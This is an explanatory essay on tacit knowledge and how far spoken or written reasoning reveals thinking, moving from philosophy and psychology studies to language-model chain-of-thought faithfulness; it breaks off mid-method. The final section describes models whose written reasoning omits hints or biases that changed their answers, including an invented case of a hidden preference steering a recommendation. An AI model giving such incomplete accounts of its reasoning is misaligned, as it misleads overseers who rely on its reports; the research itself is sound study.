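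The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it down, but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles has written down 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million more to come.

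The Tortoise accepts every statement in the notebook but never draws the conclusion, Z. Each time Achilles writes down the rule that would take them to Z, the rule becomes one more statement to accept. Ryle retells the story with a dull pupil and concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to do something. Stanley could reply that a pupil who won't take the step doesn't really understand the word "if". That reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning, and even if the theory is correct, the pupil won't gain that understanding from another line in the notebook.

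The Tortoise lacks only a small ability, though. Logicians can set out the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" so that every step after the starting formulas uses a single rule: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q. Someone who can apply that rule, and recognise when a formula fits a pattern, can check a proof of any length. So every written record depends on abilities its reader already has, but sometimes the reader needs very little ability to use it.

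Most instructions depend on knowledge and skills that they don't explain. Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting Automatically* that to follow written instructions, you may need to know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use the screwdriver. People who have these skills seldom notice that they are using them, so a writer can easily forget that a reader might lack them.

### What people rely on

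Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why people can't say some of what they know. For example, a woman feeling her way along a dark path with a stick attends to the stones at its tip by relying on pressures against her palm that she hardly notices. Polanyi argues that people can put knowledge into words when they attend to it, but are unsure or ignorant of knowledge they only rely on while attending to something else.

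His *Logic of Tacit Inference* calls what a person relies on "proximal" and what they attend to "distal". The woman with the stick relies on the pressures and attends to the stones. When someone recognises a face, the same features are proximal as separate details and distal as a whole.

If the woman turns her attention to her palm, she can describe the pressures, but she loses track of the stones. Polanyi holds that we cannot focus on something while also relying on it to attend to something else, and that focusing wholly on a detail destroys its meaning. A think-aloud protocol would therefore always have a gap, because people could report what they were attending to at each moment but not what they were relying on to do it. What goes unreported can change, however. On the next stretch of path she could attend to her palm and report the pressures, although they may feel different once she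 is thinking about them.

### Untold or untellable?

Polanyi later summarized his view as "we can know more than we can tell". This could mean that people haven't yet put some of their knowledge into words, or that nobody ever could. The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, into three kinds according to what prevents people from telling it.

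*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but hasn't, perhaps because it is a secret or because they don't realise that others lack it. Collins studied a team at Moscow State University that had spent 20 years measuring how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western laboratories couldn't reproduce the results and grew suspicious of them, until scientists from both sides made the measurements together. One useful trick, which anyone could have written down, was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it across your nose.

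*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, as in riding a bicycle. Scientists can describe what a cyclist does. Polanyi noted that a rider who begins to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and that for a given lean the curve must be tighter at low speeds. In symbols:

1/r = g tan θ / v²

Here r is the radius of the curve, θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist leaning by 5 degrees at 4 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 19 metres. At half that speed, the radius falls to less than 5 metres. No beginner could work this out while falling. Collins observes that if bicycles fell over slowly enough, as they would in very low gravity, people could ride by following the instructions. So this knowledge can be put into words, but people can't apply it fast enough.

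An observer can sometimes find words that the skilled person has never used. When Matsushita was developing a bread-making machine in 1985, the software developer Ikuko Tanaka became an apprentice to a hotel baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Her description captured an important part of his skill, but the engineers still needed a year of experiments to build a prototype that could twist the dough as he did.

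*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. It includes the unwritten rules of a language and how drivers in a particular city expect a cyclist to behave. Collins says that nobody knows how to make this knowledge explicit, or can even foresee a way to do it. This makes it the best candidate for knowledge that can't be told, but a text can convey a rule without stating it. A reader of old letters could learn how people of the time politely turned down an invitation, even if none of the writers mentioned a rule.

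### A fact grasped in a practical way

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their definition, as simplified in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some method of cycling that she knows she could use, and she grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation". They argued partly from grammar. If Hannah knows where to catch the bus, she knows a fact about where it stops, and "knows how to ride" has the same form as "knows where to catch".

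A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Stanley and Williamson imagine a man who looks into a mirror, mistakes it for a window, and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire. When he realises that they are *his*, he is thinking of the same man in a different way, and now he will act.

Without the part about practical modes, Stanley and Williamson's definition has an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but she might drown if someone threw her into the pool. Stanley and Williamson can answer that she knows the fact but doesn't grasp it in the practical way.

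Many critics find this answer obscure. John Koethe worries that it uses know-how to define know-how. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes can't solve the problem. Stanley later considered doing without practical modes. He suggested that "you could swim like that" can mean either that you could after training or that you could in your present physical state, and that a swimmer has to know the latter.

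Glick has a counterexample to this too. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that the way shown is how she can swim in her present state, but she could still drown. The example is a little strange, because Mary is supposed to have kept an ability that is no use to her in the water, but it shows that learning the right fact from a film isn't enough to know how to swim.

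The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can perform and specifies how to combine them. Similarly, a person thinks of a task practically if she represents it through instructions she can carry out. Pavese's view ties know-how to ability more closely than that of Stanley and Williamson, who thought that a ski instructor could know how to do a stunt she couldn't do herself.

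If Stanley and Williamson are right, someone who sees a film of a swimmer captioned "this is how to do it" may learn the same fact that the swimmer knows, but the caption won't give her a practical grasp of it. A longer text will help only if it divides the stroke into things she can already do, so the same text can help one reader and not another. "Breathe out while your face is in the water" is useful to a person who can put her face in the water without panicking. "Feel the water against your forearm" may mean little to her until she has been swimming for months.

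Some of the skill may not divide into readable instructions. Neil Levy and Ellen Fridland object that Stanley and Williamson's theory leaves out representations that don't consist of concepts, which they say people use to control their movements. Pavese thinks the theory can include them. If so, the swimmer's know-how would still represent how to swim, but part of it would be in a form she couldn't write down as a sentence. A scientist might describe that part from the outside, as Polanyi did for the cyclist.

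### Catching a frisbee

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell had a long dispute about whether concepts are involved when people act without reflecting. Dreyfus held that thinking disrupts skilled action. According to Pavese's *Intelligence Socialism*, he believed that an absorbed expert doesn't need a mental representation even of her goal. He applied this to chess as well as crafts, citing a grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position.

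McDowell agreed that experts often act without deliberating, but he argued that their actions can still involve concepts. In a 2007 reply to Dreyfus, he describes a person who catches a passing frisbee on the spur of the moment. She doesn't plan her arm movements, but she understands what she is doing as catching the frisbee. If asked why she caught it, she can answer, even if only to say that she felt like it. A dog may catch a frisbee equally well, but it isn't acting on any such understanding. McDowell also explained Knoblauch's bad throws differently, attributing them to his detached attention to his own movements rather than to concepts as such.

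Dreyfus thinks that stepping back to give a reason changes the experience, so the woman's answer wouldn't show what had guided her hand. Observation probably can't settle this disagreement, since both philosophers expect her to catch the frisbee without a word and give a sensible answer afterwards.

McDowell and Dreyfus would both expect a transcript of the catch to be blank, but they would interpret what the catcher adds later differently. If McDowell is right, she is putting into words something that already had a form suited to words, so she can partly fill a gap in the transcript. Much of what she adds may depend on expressions such as "like this", which will mean little to a reader who can't see her hand. If Dreyfus is right, she is producing a new description of something that never had that form. The description might be accurate, but it wouldn't restore a missing part of her thinking.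 McDowell's example is most convincing about what she was doing and why, and she could explain both without being able to say how her hand met the frisbee.

### Whether skills in words are more intelligent

The gaps in a written record would matter less if wordless skills took little intelligence. Pavese calls it *intelligence elitism* to think that theoretical or intellectual skills, such as mathematics and chess, have a special connection with intelligence that carpentry and football lack. By her account, intelligence tests have been elitist from the start, because they measure verbal, logical and mathematical skills and leave out drawing and manual dexterity. Everyday speech is elitist too, in that people more readily conclude that someone is a genius when they hear she is a maths genius than when they hear she is a football genius.

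Pavese defends the opposite view, *intelligence socialism*. She begins with a definition that many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept, on which behaviour is intelligent if it serves a goal, changes to suit new circumstances and improves with experience. Physical skills pass this test. Competitive climbers have to solve unfamiliar routes with little time to inspect them, and the most skilled potters are the likeliest to succeed with new shapes and techniques. In a study from 1959, workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years were still getting faster. (Speed alone is weak evidence, since a repetitive habit can also become faster.)

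The definition may be too generous. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds a sensible response to every possible input by looking it up in an enormous table. The definition might count this machine as intelligent, though arguably it isn't. Pavese therefore adds that similar effects usually have similar causes. If a dancer and a mathematician both adapt flexibly to new problems, the mental structures behind their behaviour are probably similar too. Block's machine shows that similar behaviour can have different causes, but it is imaginary, and Pavese claims only to shift the burden of proof to the elitists. She also allows that some physical skills take less intelligence than some theoretical ones, but denies that this is *because* they are physical.

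Her argument makes it risky to judge intelligence by how much someone can write about what they do. If she is right, a boxer's nearly blank transcript is no evidence that boxing takes less intelligence than geometry. But it is also no evidence that a geometer's transcript leaves out as much. Two skills can take equal intelligence even if only one produces results that a person can write down.

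## How much of a person's reasoning can be recovered from what they say?

We can learn about a geometer's reasoning from her transcript only if what she says depends on what she is thinking. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that it did. They trusted participants' key presses and answers, but dismissed remarks made along the way as introspection, which they thought could suggest theories but not test them.

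*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) points out that an answer is a verbal report too. Experimenters make people state the solution to a problem, not just raise a hand when they have solved it, because it is hard to see how people could state the solution without having found it. Remarks made along the way can be trustworthy for the same reason. If someone sliding numbered tiles into order says "I'm trying to get the top row right first", and her next moves do exactly that, she very probably had that goal. A "yes" to the question "Did you use any subgoals?" is much weaker evidence, because she could say yes without remembering anything about how she solved the puzzle.

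### What passes through working memory

According to Ericsson and Simon, people who think aloud report the contents of short-term memory, which psychologists now usually call working memory. It holds only a few items at a time, perhaps four. These come from the senses or from long-term memory, and new items soon replace them. People can report what is in working memory now and some of what was there a moment ago, but they can't report anything that never entered it.

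Suppose someone thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 45 in her head. At different moments, her working memory might hold the 7 from 17, a carried 3, the intermediate result 315 and the final answer, 765. She could mention any of these. If she adds 3 and 4, she can report only the answer, because she retrieves it from long-term memory in one step. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to include steps as short as a second or two, but no shorter. Recognising a familiar face takes a fraction of that time and leaves only the result to report, "it's Anna".

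Practice makes more of the steps impossible to report. Ericsson and Simon compare it to compiling a computer program, which means translating the whole program into machine instructions in advance instead of interpreting it line by line. The compiled program runs about ten times as fast, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. A beginner may therefore be able to report a step that an expert can't.

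The theory also distinguishes three levels of verbalization by how much work the speaker has to do to produce the words:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices words or numbers that are already in mind | "Seven fives are thirty-five, carry three" | None |
| 2 | Finds words for something in another form, such as an image | "The sofa's on its end, and now the arm is catching on the door" | Slows it down |
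| 3 | Gives reasons, or picks out one type of thought to report | "I'm turning it this way because the legs stick out" | May change its course |

Thinking aloud covers the first two levels, but explaining belongs to the third because it makes people look for information they would otherwise have ignored. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did much better on a harder version. Asking for reasons is therefore useful in teaching, but it doesn't show researchers how people normally solve the puzzle, because it changes how they solve it.

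Simply voicing thoughts had no such effect in a 1973 experiment by Karpf, in which people had to work out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in a pair. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked in silence, but they took about 50% longer.

Even on this theory, transcripts have gaps. Some information never enters working memory. Some does, but the speaker is too busy to mention it, since people tend to fall silent when a problem becomes difficult. The rest is forgotten before anyone asks. The first two causes leave gaps where the thinking is most skilled and where it is hardest. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters thinking aloud often left out the information that led them straight to a move. The best-known defenders of think-aloud protocols therefore claim they are trustworthy but do not claim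 they are complete.

### The reasons people give

Three years earlier, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

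In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected "ocean" and "moon" to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

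Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people who are asked why they did something don't look up a memory of how it happened. They judge what would be a plausible cause, much as they would for a stranger. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had students read a file about a woman applying for a job. Five details varied between copies of the file or its instructions, such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview and whether the student expected to meet her. The students judged her in four respects and said how far each detail had influenced them. Other students, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such details would affect their judgement. The correlations were:

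| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports of what had influenced them were accurate for intelligence, where everybody knows that good grades are supposed to count, but bore little relation to the real effects on the other three judgements. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the three low ones are very imprecise. Outsiders who had read nothing gave much the same answers for all four judgements, which is odd if the readers were consulting a private record of their own thinking.

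This evidence has limitations. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people turned out no better. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that they reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that shoppers might deny the influence of position because admitting it would sound foolish.

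The detergent study has another weakness. If a word pair raises the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half the people who gave that answer would have given it anyway. A student who says "my mother uses it" may well be right, and the experimenter can't tell which students are. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly, about a third of students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. That isn't absurdly low, but the reports didn't match the estimated effects of particular words. Nobody reported an influence for some words, while for others up to 2.4 times as many people reported one as the experimenters estimated had been influenced. This mismatch is stronger evidence against self-knowledge than the denials are.

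### One experiment, two readings

Both pairs of psychologists discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and Maier told participants to tie the ends together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord in motion as he walked around the room. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but gave explanations such as "It just dawned on me". Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

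Maier also showed some people a second hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help anyone. Everyone who saw both hints credited the useless one and denied that the helpful one, the moving cord, had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even people who credited the right hint may have done so because it sounded plausible.

Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who forgot the hint were those who said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step also reported the hint. On their theory, the moving cord may have led to the solution so directly that it passed through working memory too briefly to be remembered. This explains why people left out the real hint. To explain why they credited the false one, Ericsson and Simon need another part of their theory, that people who can't remember a cause will infer one if someone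 insists on an answer.

The two theories are closer here than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson allow that he may have had this image and that it may even have helped, but they deny that it was the process that solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon would record his report of the image as data and leave the researcher to work out what the image contributed.

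Most of the evidence against verbal reports therefore concerns answers to "Why did you do that?", while Ericsson and Simon defend answers to "What are you thinking now?" A reader of a transcript should trust "thirteen minus nine is four" more than "I started with thirteen because it looked awkward".

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon about how much problem-solving happens outside attention. Nisbett and Wilson take the mathematician Henri Poincaré as typical. He said that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, with nothing in his earlier thoughts seeming to lead to it. Ericsson and Simon reply that such stories are anecdotes, often told many years later. They prefer a 1937 study by Durkin, in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some solutions felt sudden to the solver, but the transcripts always contained the steps that led up to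 them. Later experiments, in which thinking aloud harmed performance on insight problems, make this reply look too confident.

What people say about their reasoning also depends on when they are asked. In *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (2015), experienced golfers explained their thoughts aloud while playing six holes, then gave interviews ten minutes, one day and two days later. Only 38 to 41% of the factors they said had influenced their decisions matched between the recording and an interview. We can't tell from this which account was right, particularly as the golfers were explaining themselves on the course too.

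### Does talking change the thinking?

Even an accurate transcript of someone's thoughts would be misleading if talking changed how they solved the problem. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who talked during a task and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did (the average correlation was −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Talking of any sort tended to make people slower.

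Ericsson and Simon had predicted these results, though Ericsson was also testing his own theory. The average effect can also be near zero even if talking harms performance on some tasks. The insight problems used by Schooler and colleagues may be one example, so there is more reason to worry that talking disrupted the reasoning in a transcript of an insight problem than in a transcript of long division.

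Jonathan Schooler later helped to test what happens when people think aloud with no problem to solve. Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, had 111 students spend 15 minutes letting their minds wander aloud and 15 minutes doing so silently. Of 21 qualities of the students' thoughts, such as how creative or goal-directed they were, only three differed between the sessions: how private the thoughts were, how often the mind went blank and how difficult the session was. Of 18 topics, only love, sex and relationships differed. In a second study, 102 people thought either aloud or silently, and the two groups changed the subject about equally often and were about equally aware of doing so.

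With 39 comparisons, a couple of differences could easily arise by chance. But people would probably hold back about private thoughts and love in front of a psychologist, so these differences may well be real. The evidence about silent thought still consists of what people said afterwards, and there is no recording of the silent sessions to compare with the spoken ones.

### Nearly five thousand attempts at 24

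Reading think-aloud protocols is slow, so classic studies often had only a handful of participants. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the work and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They recruited 700 people online to play ten Game of 24 puzzles each, with three minutes per puzzle. They asked 640 of them to think aloud and gave the other 60 no instructions to talk. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether people in the think-aloud group were speaking and prompted those who had gone quiet.

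Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Excluding these and some smaller groups of trials left 4,947 trials from 541 people. A program transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a *search graph*, a diagram of the positions a player reached and the moves between them. Two of the researchers also coded 50 trials by hand. The model's graphs matched theirs less closely than theirs matched each other, but usually looked sensible. The model coded all the transcripts in less than two hours for $74, whereas the researchers would have needed about 816 hours each.

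On the same puzzles, people who thought aloud found a solution in 49% of trials, compared with 53% for those who didn't. If thinking aloud had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.067), so it might lower the success rate by a few percentage points or not at all. Thinking aloud did slow people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1 (p = 0.008).

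A better test of whether talking changes people's reasoning is whether it changes which puzzles they find hard, since a different method should make some puzzles relatively easier and others harder. Wurgaft and colleagues split the think-aloud players into two halves and found that the halves' success rates across puzzles correlated at 0.83. The correlation between players who thought aloud and players who didn't was 0.79, which isn't significantly different. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only 30 puzzles, and the same puzzles could be hard with either method. The researchers also had to drop think-aloud trials in which people said nothing useful, and they couldn't drop the equivalent trials from the other group.

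The graphs contain information that scores alone do not. People solved only 20% of the puzzles that require division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed a division puzzle, 47% had never tried dividing. Assuming they would have mentioned division if they had thought of it, people often failed because they hadn't considered it, rather than because of their arithmetic. Players also repeated the same sequences of two or three moves far more often than a program that moved at random, which suggests that they shared some strategies.

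### Three moves and a missing reason

Take 4, 9, 10 and 13 again. A player might say, "13 minus 9 is 4, 10 minus 4 is 6, 4 times 6." In the search graph, each set of available numbers is a state, and each calculation leads to the next:

{4, 9, 10, 13} → {4, 4, 10} → {4, 6} → {24}

Counting both orders of subtraction and division, a player has up to 36 possible first moves, then 18, then 6, which makes up to 3,888 ways to play the puzzle. The transcript, only a dozen words long, narrows these down to almost one.

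It is only almost one because the second state contains two 4s, the original and the result of 13 − 9. The player may have subtracted the new 4 from 10 and multiplied by the original:

4 × (10 − (13 − 9)) = 24

Or she may have subtracted the original and multiplied by the new one:

(13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24

The words and the graph are the same, but the two calculations could come from different ideas. In the first, she might have kept the 4 and looked for a way to make 6 from the other three numbers. In the second, she might have looked for two pairs that would multiply to make 24. Suppose the next puzzle is 4, 5, 5 and 5. If she keeps the 4 again, she can find 5 + 5 ÷ 5 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. If she looks for two pairs to multiply, she will fail, because no such pairs exist. A reader who can't tell which idea she had can check her answer but can't predict whether she will solve the next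 puzzle.

Like the bare written solution to this puzzle, the transcript doesn't show why 13 − 9 came to mind. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this omission, because recognition puts a promising move into working memory without leaving a trace of the moves it passed over. If the experimenter asked her why she chose 13 − 9, she would probably give a sensible reason, but Nisbett and Wilson's findings on readers of job applications suggest that it might not be the real one.

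A fuller transcript would reveal more of the player's reasoning. If she had first said "13 plus 10 is 23, no," the graph would include a dead end at {4, 9, 23}. If she had said "I've got a 4, so I need a 6," the coders would have drawn an arrow backwards from the goal to {4, 6}, leaving much less unexplained. But people rarely state such subgoals aloud. Only 9% of trials contained one, and 58% of players never mentioned any. Players who set one subgoal solved the puzzle more often than those who set none (65% against 53%), though this pattern was weaker or absent when other language models coded the transcripts. Some of the players who mentioned no subgoals may have worked backwards without saying so.

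### Choosing between theories of a choice

A record of what someone says can help a researcher choose between possible explanations even if it doesn't state the person's reason. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. She may have weighed each sum by its probability and decided that the extra $1,000 was worth little to her, or she may follow a rule of taking whatever is certain. Her choice fits both explanations, but if she says "at least I know I'll get it", the rule becomes more likely.

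Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested on a larger scale whether such remarks help. They had data from 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between risky options. A language model wrote small programs that might reproduce a person's choices, and the researchers tested each program on ten choices the model hadn't seen. The model then tried to improve on the best program so far. In one condition it had only the person's choices, and in the other it also had the person's words.

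Programs written with the help of participants' words fitted the unseen choices better on average (p = 0.001), with an improvement for 59.7% of participants. Xie and colleagues also sorted the best programs into families, such as those that combine each option's gains, losses and probabilities before comparing the options, and those that apply if-then rules. Adding the words put the best program in a different family for 69.4% of participants.

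The better predictions are the more convincing result because they were tested on unseen choices. The change in program family is harder to interpret, since a language model may write a different sort of program each time it runs, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the family changes when nothing new is added. A program can also predict a person's choices without working the way she does. Still, her words shouldn't have improved predictions of her own next choices if they were only stories she made up afterwards, or what anyone would say about gambling.

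### Surgeons who skip steps

Most players of the Game of 24 are not experts, and Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that experts' reasoning should be harder to reconstruct, because practice has removed more of their steps from working memory. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which the surgeon cuts an emergency airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with six surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

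Surgeons could describe some of the missing steps when interviewers asked systematically. Questions about each decision and its alternatives raised the share of steps that a surgeon described from 44% to 66%. In Harry Collins's terms, much of what the lessons lacked was relational tacit knowledge, which someone could state but hasn't. Trainees can't ask for it, though, if they don't know that a step is missing. The study is small, and its list of steps pooled the knowledge of several surgeons, so any one surgeon was unlikely to mention them all.

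Experts can also seem to know their own methods when they are only repeating what they were taught. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could state with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different test scores or financial figures. Both professions teach explicit rules about this. A stockbroker might have given the same answer before evaluating any shares, in which case it would describe his training and match his actual thinking only by chance.

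### Running a sugar factory

A stronger claim is that people can learn to do something without ever acquiring knowledge they could state. The best-known evidence comes from Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984), who had people manage an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. Each turn, the manager chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer followed a rule that the managers didn't know:

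P = 2W − P′ + e

P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the number of workers in hundreds, P′ is the previous output, and e is a random term of −1, 0 or +1. If the previous output was 5,000 tons, 700 workers will produce about 9,000, which is the target. But if the manager then keeps 700 workers, as seems sensible, the next output will be about 5,000 again, since 14 − 9 = 5. To stay at 9,000, she needs 900 workers.

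With practice, people became better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Explaining the task to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk while they worked. Skill and the knowledge people could state therefore seemed able to improve separately, though they weren't completely independent.

Critics have asked whether the questions tested what the managers had learned. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people controlled the factory best in situations they had met before, as if they were remembering what had worked ("when it was at 5, I put in 7") rather than following a rule. Someone who learned this way would fail a test on the general rule because she had never learned it, consciously or otherwise. Axel Buchner and colleagues (1995) added that good managers keep the factory near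 its target, so they see little of how it behaves elsewhere and may answer questions about those other situations worse than bad managers do. Ericsson and Simon had made a similar complaint about older experiments, in which people sorted examples correctly but couldn't state the experimenter's definition.

William Stanley and colleagues (1989) used a fairer test. They asked people to record instructions for somebody else periodically as they practised, then gave those instructions to beginners. The instructions helped the beginners, so the learners could put a useful part of their skill into words. But the learners' own performance had improved well before their instructions became helpful. The ability to explain the skill seems to have developed later than the skill itself, so a transcript from the middle of learning would have been the most misleading.

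### Male or female?

Chick sexing is also reputed to be a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males within a day or so of hatching. A professional opens the chick's vent, glances inside for less than half a second and decides, sorting about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Becoming this good traditionally took years of practice. A think-aloud protocol of someone at work would contain little more than the decision for each chick.

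Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) studied photographs with a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks, to find out where he looked. They then showed 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult types, to novices, who got about 60% right, when guessing would have given 50%. After brief instructions on where to find a small structure in the vent and how to judge whether it bulged or was flat or hollow, the novices got 84% right. Professionals did about as well on the same photographs.

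The novices still couldn't have taken over at a hatchery. They had clear pictures and plenty of time, and the instructions didn't teach them to hold a live chick or find the structure at a glance. But telling males from females, which had seemed the most mysterious part, could be explained in a few sentences. The sexer's own commentary would never have supplied them. Two psychologists had to question him, look at what he was looking at, and test their description on people who didn't have the skill.

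## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Researchers can experiment on a language model far more freely than the two psychologists could on the chick sexer. They can ask a question, then ask it again with one detail changed, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. They can also rewrite part of its reasoning and restart it from there, or change the numbers inside it while it runs.

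### Through the text and around it

When a model finishes its chain of thought and produces an answer, the question is still part of its input. Information can therefore reach the answer by two routes:

- question → chain of thought → answer
- question → answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses these routes to define three properties of a chain. P is the prompt (everything the user gives the model), C is the chain and A is the answer.

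- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer, so someone who read only the chain could tell what the answer will be. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures uncertainty. If the chain leaves two answers equally likely, H is one bit, and if it leaves only one, H is zero.
- **Completeness:** the chain contains whatever mattered in the prompt. Once you know the chain, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
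- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

In an invented example, a company asks a model whether Alder or Birch will be the cheaper supplier over five years, and mentions that the finance director likes Alder. Alder charges £100,000 in the first year and Birch £96,000. In its chain of thought, the model assumes that Alder's prices will rise by 2% a year and Birch's by 5%, calculates totals of about £520,000 and £530,000, and recommends Alder.

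This chain is sufficient, because anyone who reads the totals can predict the recommendation. It is necessary if different totals would have led to a different recommendation. But suppose the model would have assumed 3% for both suppliers if nobody had mentioned the director, making Birch about £21,000 cheaper. In that case, the director's preference determined the recommendation, and the chain doesn't mention it.

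The formula for completeness would not detect this. Once you know the totals, knowing about the director doesn't help you predict the recommendation, because her influence passed through the text as a 2% assumption. The formula detects only influence that bypasses the text, as when the suppliers come out equal in the chain but the model recommends Alder anyway. Explaining why the model chose Alder requires the stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), under which a faithful chain must identify every factor that mattered and correctly describe how the factors combined to produce the answer.

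### What a gain in accuracy can show

A simple way to check whether a model needs written reasoning is to compare its accuracy with and without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly when it has to reply at once, and 92 when it can write a chain first. It could answer at least 82 of those 92 questions without the chain. On 100 hard questions, the chain raises its score from 10 to 85, so at least 75 of the 85 correct answers needed the chain.

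The easy questions don't show that the model didn't use its text, since a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may still read it off a table. The hard questions don't show that the text is complete, either. Even if the supplier calculation were too long for the model to do without writing, the chain would still leave out the director.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful chain of thought either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. It also found that the model's confidence in an answer tended to be lower when the answer depended on steps that should not have affected it.

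### Hints that the chain leaves out

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is complete by adding something to the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and these changed models' answers without appearing in their chains. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a long chain isn't necessarily complete.

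Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If it switches to that wrong answer, the case counts as one in which the hint had an influence.
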